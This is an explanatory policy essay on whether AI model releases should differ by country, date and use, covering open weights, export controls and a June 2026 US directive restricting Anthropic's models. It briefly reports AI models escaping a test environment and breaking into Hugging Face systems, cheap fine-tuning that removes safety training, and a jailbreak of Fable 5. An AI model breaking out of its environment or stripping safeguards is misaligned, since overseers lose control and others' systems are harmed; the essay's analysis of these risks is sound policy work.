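# Should AI models be released differently by country, by date and by use?

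## What a release decision covers, and how it can differ by place, time and use

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable public models, mostly keep those models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers, including the Chinese firms Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish models for anyone to download. Either way, the developer has to decide who may use the model, in which countries, from what date and for what purposes, and governments have begun to make some of these decisions themselves. Some people want the same rules for everyone. Others want release to depend on the country, the date or the user. Still others think such differences achieve little because models and their abilities cross borders so easily.

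A developer releases or withholds a file of numbers, called the model's weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying that cost. They can also train it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on legal documents may improve a model's legal drafting, and fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

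### From secrecy to free download

Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed". In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access, from a model no outsider can access to one whose components are all public. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and distinguished downloads available to anyone from gated downloads. The levels below largely follow the scale that Bengio and colleagues use. The right-hand column shows what power the developer keeps after release, which matters most for the rest of the argument.

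| What outsiders get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the model stays inside the company | Change it, delete it or release it later |
| Hosted access through an app | Monitor use, update the model, ban a user, withdraw the model |
| Hosted access through a programming interface (API) | The same, with a poorer view of what customers' own products do with the answers |
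| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The same, though customers may weaken safeguards in their own versions |
| Weights, for approved users only | Choose who receives a copy and sue over breaches of the licence; no view of a copy in use and no way to recall it |
| Weights, for anyone (an open-weight model) | Publish a newer version; ask websites to take the old file down |
| Weights, training data and code, for anyone | The same as for an open-weight model |

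With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the user receives only its answers, never the weights. The provider may filter both the user's requests and the model's answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what else this arrangement lets a provider do: watch for unusual activity, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off an account or shut the model down. The provider loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads.

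Hosting a model gives a provider real control over its use, but that control is easy to overestimate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that providers see little of what people do with a hosted model, and that customers who can fine-tune one through an API can override its safeguards. Closing a user's account also does not take back any attack software the model has already written for them.

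Most models that people call open source are, strictly, open-weight. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. Few leading models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Open-weight models are nonetheless strong. In the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking of 1 September 2026, Mozilla found closed models in the first four places and open ones in the next four. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best open-weight model as of 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had come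 out two days earlier, was the best American open-weight model.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights and learns a month later that the model is dangerously good at something, the developer and the websites hosting the file can delete it. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. But people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies, and a determined latecomer can get one from them. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Tse and colleagues call publication "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision. A developer that waits can still choose either option, though the delay may disadvantage other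 people.

Publishing a model's weights also leaves out most of its safeguards, such as the filters that run on the provider's servers. The weights retain the model's training to refuse, but according to Tse and colleagues a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove it. This takes some skill, but once one competent person or team posts an altered model, people without that skill can download it. Publication therefore makes the model available to hobbyists, criminals and governments at once, and the developer cannot choose who gets access.

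Limits created by leaving data out of training do survive the release of a model's weights. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with some risk to useful abilities. Tse and colleagues note that a user can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a search tool.

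Hardware and the licence remain as weaker restraints. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, put the minimum for Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. That rules out an ordinary laptop, so although anyone may download the model, in practice only those who can buy or rent powerful equipment can run it. A developer can also attach licence conditions to published weights. Z.ai requires a security review from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion if they want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such a condition may well bind a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will do much less to bind an army. Özcan and colleagues mention an allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

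### Place, time and use

A release can vary by place, which here means the user's country, nationality or ownership. A Brazilian engineer might live in Paris and work for a Chinese-owned company, so a rule has to specify which of the three counts. Both states and companies make such rules. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

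Developers can vary a release by time, choosing who gets the model first and when, if ever, to release the weights. Radar Digital's *Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with advances in AI and 3D* (2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its app and API in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that date. For less than two weeks, the model was available only as a hosted service, which Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn.

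Use is the broadest of the three, since it takes in the user, the purpose and the setting. Anthropic kept its model Mythos from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities and gave restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Zhang (2026) discusses this example in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The user matters because a request often does not reveal its purpose. A server's owner and an attacker may both ask for the weak points in the same code, in the same words. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, argue that nobody can judge a model's safety from the model alone, because safety depends so much on where and how people deploy it.

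Developers often combine these approaches. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen, its reason was that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and the API came next, and the weights followed on 28 August. Tse and colleagues describe this sequence in a framework that Z.ai staff helped to write, so it is partly the company's own account of its conduct. The dates are public, though, and they show that a staged release can take just two weeks.

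Heron is an imaginary model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and its developer varies the release by place, time and use. On 1 March the developer gives forty organisations hosted access to a version that refuses few requests. These organisations all maintain widely used programs and are based in the developer's own country or an allied one. On 1 April everyone gets hosted access except people in one country that the developer's government has barred. This public version refuses to write attack code unless the user has passed a check. On 1 October the developer publishes the weights.

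A hospital's security team in the allied country, which is not among the forty, waits a month and then has to pass the check. A student in the barred country has no access for seven months. A programmer who lives in the developer's country, but whose employer has owners in the barred one, may get access on 1 April, depending on whether the rule is based on residence or ownership. From October, the student can do everything with Heron that the hospital needed permission for, including things the public version refuses, if they have the hardware.

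Once a developer sets a date for publishing a model's weights, its limits by place and by use last only until that date, whatever their wording. A developer or government that wants to exclude some users permanently has to keep the weights from being published.

### Three different events that people call a leak

The word "leak" covers very different events. In the most literal kind, a copy of the weights gets out through theft or an insider. If this happened to Heron in March, whoever held the copy could ignore every limit the developer had set on place, time and use. The damage would spread further if the thief posted the weights publicly than if a government stole them and kept them secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The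 lack of known thefts is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially since a government that stole a model would have little reason to announce it.

An excluded person may instead get hosted access, for example by borrowing an account, disguising their location or buying through a middleman. This gets around limits by place and limits on who the user is, but it gets around a limit by time only if the borrowed account belongs to someone in the early group. Limits on purpose partly hold, because a student in a barred country who logs in through a friend's ordinary account gets the same refusals as the friend. The developer can also notice the pattern and close the account, whereas it cannot shut off a stolen copy.

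Reproduction happens when another developer builds a model with much the same ability, through its own research or through distillation, which means training on the stronger model's answers. Unlike the other failures, it doesn't require anything to escape. Heron's weights remain secret and its account checks may work perfectly. The limit by time fails first, because the developer's head start ends on the day the rival model comes out. Limits by place and use also fail if the rival publishes its weights, or sells hosted access in the barred country without similar checks, but they can survive if the rival applies the same limits as Heron's developer.

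Anyone arguing about leaks therefore has to specify which event they mean. Better data-centre security helps prevent theft but does nothing about borrowed accounts. Identity checks help against borrowed accounts and may slow distillation somewhat, but they cannot stop a competitor's independent research.

### Marginal risk and substitutes

How much a release decision matters depends on what people could do without the release. Researchers define marginal risk as the risk if the developer releases the model minus the risk if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues include both existing models and other technologies in the no-release case. Tse and colleagues conclude that releasing a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, however alarming its abilities look in isolation.

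How much risk a release seems to add can depend on what the model is compared with. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI. Publishing the weights seems to add a lot of risk compared with offering that closed model, which has filters and monitoring, but little compared with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that scored about the same and that anyone could already download. According to Zhang, OpenAI still concluded that publication could add new biological capabilities. Zhang warns that evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline, and Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

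Bengio and colleagues also stress that small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 3 per cent over the level before it, the total increase is about 34 per cent (1.03 to the power of ten is about 1.34), even though each release looks harmless compared with the previous one. A developer that always uses last month's models as the baseline will miss this cumulative increase.

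How much a limit affects the people it excludes depends on whether they have a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them much the same capability. Whether one exists depends on the task. For a translator in the barred country, last year's open-weight model may do nearly as well as Heron. It may not for someone hunting unknown flaws in software. Open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity, by six to seven months according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A good substitute weakens both the case for a limit and the complaint against it. If the student can download something as capable as Heron, barring the student protects almost nobody and does the student very little harm. Where no substitute exists, the limit may hold back an attacker, but it will also hold back a hospital in the same country that wanted to use Heron to find flaws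 in its own systems before an attacker did.

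## The case for one rule everywhere

Some people think a release rule should treat every country alike, but they disagree about what the rule should be. Those who favor precaution think a developer that considers a model too dangerous for one country should not publish its weights anywhere. Those who favor openness think everyone should have the same access, and that no state or company should decide which countries deserve a model.

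### The precautionary version

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can get them.
2. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop people from altering them.
3. Tests of the original model therefore reveal little about the versions that people end up using.
4. Some harms, such as an epidemic or an attack on software used worldwide, spread far beyond the country where someone causes them.
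5. So if a model is too dangerous for people in one country to have, its developer should not publish the weights anywhere.

Chai Toh and Vasu Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, who wrote *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put most weight on the point about testing. They cite one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that got similar results with about a hundred training examples. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are only a rough guide to current models. Özcan and colleagues also point to research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

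The conclusion also depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose that publishing Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, would help hospitals in 150 countries but would also let a gang in one country steal bank details. Publication might be worth it despite the theft, but not if the gang could shut down power grids on several continents. The argument is therefore strong for catastrophic harms that cross borders. If people applied it to every harm, they would withhold a model from everyone whenever one group anywhere could use it to do harm.

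The argument also applies only to weights, so a developer could accept all of it and still sell hosted access in every country or in just a few.

### The open version

Here the reasons are more political:

1. A person's nationality is poor evidence of what they will do with a model.
2. Governments and companies that choose which countries get a model have interests of their own, and the choice gives them power over the countries they leave out.
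3. No international body has the standing to make that choice for everyone.
4. Published weights are the only form of access that nobody can later withdraw from a country.
5. So developers should offer models to everyone on the same terms, preferably by publishing the weights.

Few supporters of open models defend all five points, but many defend some of them. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that "responsible openness" of models and fair access to computing power and data are essential for India and the Global South. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain did not sign. Companies such as NVIDIA and Hugging Face also favour open weights. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict the most capable models, concede that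 open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, check it independently and depend less on a few providers.

A recent event supports the fourth premise. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers could do nothing, whereas no government could have deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. But this premise supports publishing weights, which is a separate matter from treating countries equally. A developer could treat all countries equally without publishing weights, by giving them the same hosted access or no access at all.

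Allowing every country to use the same models would also leave much of the inequality in AI use. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Export rules can't explain most of that gap, since many people in those regions are already allowed to use the leading models.

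The two camps differ most over what to do before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act later. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Monitoring makes more sense for a hosted model, which the provider can still withdraw, than for published weights. But the precautionary side also has to say what evidence would persuade it that a model is safe to publish, or the delay will become permanent.

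### One rule is easier to run

Under any rule that applies everywhere, a developer doesn't need to find out where users live, which passports they hold or who owns their employers. In the Heron example, the programmer who lives in the developer's country but works for a company with owners in the barred country would no longer be a hard case. A business that builds a product on a model would know the product could work in every market.

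AI companies want some of this predictability for themselves. OpenAI asks for "harmonized frameworks for frontier lab transparency and accountability" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence "to avoid a race to the bottom" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). But both companies are asking governments to regulate developers alike, and governments could do that while still giving each other's citizens unequal access.

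A rule also has to last if people are to plan around it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Some of this revision is sensible because the models change so fast, but it weakens the claim that a single rule would let everyone know what to expect.

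### What company safety frameworks do

The leading developers publish frameworks for managing the worst risks from their models. They promise stronger protections if a model crosses a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds look much like a single worldwide rule, because they mostly depend on what the model can do.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds, none of which depends on the user's country. One covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons of that kind, and a third covers AI that automates research. The fourth depends partly on how people use the model, because it applies to systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets".

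Anthropic's protections do depend on the user. To reduce weapons risks, the company runs classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It also promises "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". A vetted biologist may therefore get answers that other customers don't.

Similarly, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Neither test depends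 on who the user is or where they live.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. It later confirmed that Astra had reached this level, OpenAI's highest threshold, but still released the model widely. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. It had planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI decided how much protection Astra needed based on the model's capability, and made access to the riskiest functions depend on the user.

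Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on deployment, according to Toh and Jain, who cite the 2024 version. They say that it, like the other two companies' frameworks, sets duties for developers but leaves mostly open who may use the resulting model.

These thresholds may change soon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promises to revise the company's framework to reflect the abilities of future models and the settings they work in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing document dates from 2023. OpenAI's announcement followed an incident in which its models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, so the company's immediate worry was what models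 do during development. It announced no change in how it treats different countries.

The thresholds are the same in every country, but the companies' promises depend on their competitors. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

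That worry is reasonable, but it makes these frameworks less precautionary than they first appear. A strict precautionary rule would forbid a dangerous release whatever competitors did.

### A top tier that nobody publishes

In autumn 2026 Toh and Jain proposed something closer to the strict version. Public bodies would sort AI systems into three tiers, with less open access for more dangerous systems.

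| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI | Anyone, even anonymously | Public |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Public for some of the less capable systems; gated or withheld for others |
| 3 | The most capable systems | Vetted organisations, with records of their use | Never public |

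An assessor would give each system a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people use it (D), and its declared purpose and record of safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose a company offers a tutoring program that scores 1 for purpose and 2 for capability. If the program can also work for long periods without supervision and control its users' accounts, it may score 3 for autonomy, which would put it in Tier 3 despite its harmless purpose. To separate Tier 2 from Tier 3, the proposal would give the most weight to tests of dangerous abilities, ahead of general benchmarks or the amount of computing used in training. It also includes a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build a system.

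The proposal combines a worldwide ban on publishing the top models with hosted access that depends on the user. As written, it does not rank countries. But it gives no numerical boundaries for the tiers, and it acknowledges that the science of testing models is young. A regulator would therefore have to make the hardest judgement, which is how dangerous a model must be before publishing it is banned.

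Countries could also disagree about which tier a model belongs in. Toh and Jain would let national AI safety institutes assign tiers within their own countries, coordinated by an international standards body. If one institute put a model in Tier 3 and another put it in the lower part of Tier 2, a developer in the more permissive country could publish the weights, and people in the stricter country could download them. To prevent this, the standards body would have to get every country with a leading developer to agree. Toh and Jain admit that some developers will publish regardless, and claim only that their system would make this rarer and more costly.

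### Changing the model instead of the access

Moonshot would probably have had to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro unpublished under these tiers, because it was so close to the best closed models. Instead, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and gave everyone the same weights. This fits the open version of the one-rule argument and partly addresses the precautionary version.

According to Constantin's report, the filtering cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This doubled its failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the model would otherwise have gained.

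So a developer can weaken a particular ability before release and still publish a leading open-weight model. This does not show that the model was safe to publish, because it still scored 81 per cent and is far better at hacking than an older public model that scored 33 per cent. Anyone worried by the older model should be more worried by this one.

A single test score also leaves out much of what matters. The lost points might come from the most damaging attacks, or just from those that depended on memorised examples. Someone might restore the missing knowledge with fine-tuning or a search tool. Defenders may have lost something too, since they often need to know how an attack works to stop it.

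The model probably kept so much of its hacking ability because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better in biology, because a model can know nothing about making viruses more infectious and still be useful to most people.

### Countries differ

One objection to both versions is that countries have different laws, defences and alternatives to the model, so a rule that ignores these differences may be wrong for almost every country.

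Countries do regulate AI differently. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the EU had a voluntary code asking developers to take safety measures before release, while China's rules concentrated on matters such as content and intellectual property. Britain had no specific framework for open-weight models, and the United States had no enforceable one. Supporters of a single rule can answer that it need only be a minimum. Each country could still add laws for its own hospitals or banks without asking the developer to treat its citizens differently. This works quite well for hosted models but less well for published weights, because a country that wants a stricter rule can punish people for using a model but will struggle to keep the model out.

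When a model's weights are to be published, poor defences in one country are a reason to delay publication everywhere or to give that country extra help, but not a good reason to exclude it. A country with few security experts may suffer more when attackers get a model like Heron. But keeping Heron from that country's residents would do little to protect them, because someone on another continent can still attack their hospitals. It would also deprive those hospitals of a way to find their own flaws.

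Substitutes cause more trouble for the precautionary version, because refusing to publish a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability will soon spread beyond the few American companies that lead the field. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A precautionary developer can reply that many small increases in risk add up, and that others will follow only if someone refuses first. That reply is much stronger when the developer is ahead than when three comparable models are already public.

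An open-weight substitute is available almost everywhere at once, so it weakens the case for withholding a model from anyone and doesn't show that the rule should vary by country. Only hosted substitutes, which may be sold in one country but not another, give a developer a reason to treat the two countries differently.

### Whose rule would it be?

A "global" rule may come from one country, or even one company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic (2026) writes that the governance of AI risk should be "exportable". OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. The thresholds began inside a few American companies, and lawmakers in America and Europe built on them. Governments such as Kenya's and Indonesia's had little chance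 to influence the thresholds, even though these affect what their citizens can use.

Defenders of the precautionary version can say that a rule's origin does not make it wrong. A model that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous in Kenya too. They can also open up the rule-making, as Toh and Jain suggest with their standards body, which they compare to the organisation that sets technical standards for the internet. But internet standards spread largely because everyone gains from being connected. A country that is behind in AI gains much less from a rule against publishing the best models, and may suspect that the rule protects the leaders' advantage. It would have more reason to accept the rule if it helped to set the thresholds and its researchers could use the withheld models on the same terms as American researchers.

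The open version avoids only part of this objection. Anyone can use published weights without a foreign government's permission. But when Moonshot, a company in Beijing, published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it decided for the whole world that the model's remaining hacking ability was acceptable. People in other countries could choose whether to use the model, but they had no say in whether someone else could use it against them.

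## The case for deciding by country: export controls on models

Governments have long claimed a say over technology that could help a foreign army. They mostly use export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used these laws to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

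### Hostile states and trusted ones

The case for treating countries differently starts from what a hostile state could do with a model. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses. In 2025 he promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

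A foreign intelligence service has more staff, money and patience than a criminal gang, and US courts can rarely punish its officers. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A spy agency working at that speed might break into ministries and power companies before they had installed the fix.

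Nationality is poor evidence of what a person will do, as supporters of equal treatment point out, but security officials also worry about who could get the model through that person. A well-meaning engineer may live under a government that can order local companies to hand over whatever they have. This is a good reason to refuse a company in a country whose army is a real threat. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an engineer from that country who works in Seattle, and no reason to refuse a Canadian.

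The case for deciding by country also includes sharing models with allies. Allied governments and companies need strong models to find flaws in their own systems, and those that can rely on American models have less reason to buy Chinese ones. Stefanie Kam, who studies China at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, expects Washington to also treat AI exports as "strategic leverage against Beijing", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Using access as leverage can conflict with keeping customers on American models, because a customer who thinks Washington might cut off a model during a dispute has a good reason to build on something else.

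Supporters of export controls also want governments to act early. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, "You can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." If officials wait for proof that a foreign army is using a model, the army may already have copied what it needs. A licence requirement lets officials stop the transfer before they examine the evidence.

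### How US law decides what needs a licence

The Commerce Department's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company has to work out whether the regulations cover the item, whether the planned transfer is an export, and whether that export requires a licence.

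The rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They exclude published material, including software that has already spread widely. An open-weight model fits this exclusion well because anyone may download it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have been able to use the exclusion too. That argument would probably be harder to win, since the public could use Anthropic's model but never had a copy of it.

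Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export. The law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated abroad. If an American company had developed Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws, and gave its weights to an Indian engineer in its Seattle office, it might need the same licence as it would to send them to India.

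BIS normally publishes which exports need a licence. It lists each item under an Export Control Classification Number and sets out which destinations require permission. But BIS can also tell one company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule.

BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and a broader public rule often follows. NVIDIA received some as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

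### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered both advanced AI chips and model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it required a licence worldwide, with exceptions for low-risk places and approved users, and set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier places.

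The rule created a new classification number, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), which would take a machine doing a billion billion calculations a second about three years. BIS used computing as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure than, for example, skill at hacking, but two models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different capabilities.

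The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Jenner & Block describe as follows.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights covered by 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 US allies, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Almost no restriction | Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could store them, in highly secure data centres |
| 2 | Most of the rest of the world | A cap, which better security or a deal with Washington could raise | The same as in Tier 1 |
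| 3 | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | No exports | No exports |

This was close to a pure version of the security argument, allowing the most sharing with allies and the least with adversaries. Companies could check in advance which group a country was in. It also left ordinary use alone. A hospital in a Tier 2 country could not have stored a controlled model's weights itself, but the control on weights would not have stopped it from using the model on the developer's servers.

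BIS did not control open-weight models, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. Oddly, a developer would have had to satisfy the rule to send Heron's weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world.

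The rule never had much practical effect. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In April seven Republican senators argued that the rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS has not enforced it. So when the Commerce Department decided to restrict a model a year later, it had no working public rule for models and used a private letter instead.

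### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about fifty partners through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two successors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, to the public. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

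At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and applied until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report.

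Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Within hours it switched off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people".

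The order did not match the security argument well. Its legal basis was a rule about military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order applied the same restrictions to a nurse in Toronto as to an officer in the Chinese army. The government could reply that hostile services often work through other countries, so a short list of banned countries would leave gaps. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that what is publicly known about the models' hacking abilities gives the fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify controls on every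 foreign person in the world.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June. After negotiations, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on 26 June for a list of approved organisations that wanted Mythos 5. The list held more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The approval also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality, so an Indian analyst at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, while a British analyst at an unlisted bank in London could not. The government kept the ban on Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

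On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards that pass some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

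### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one in Fable 5. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

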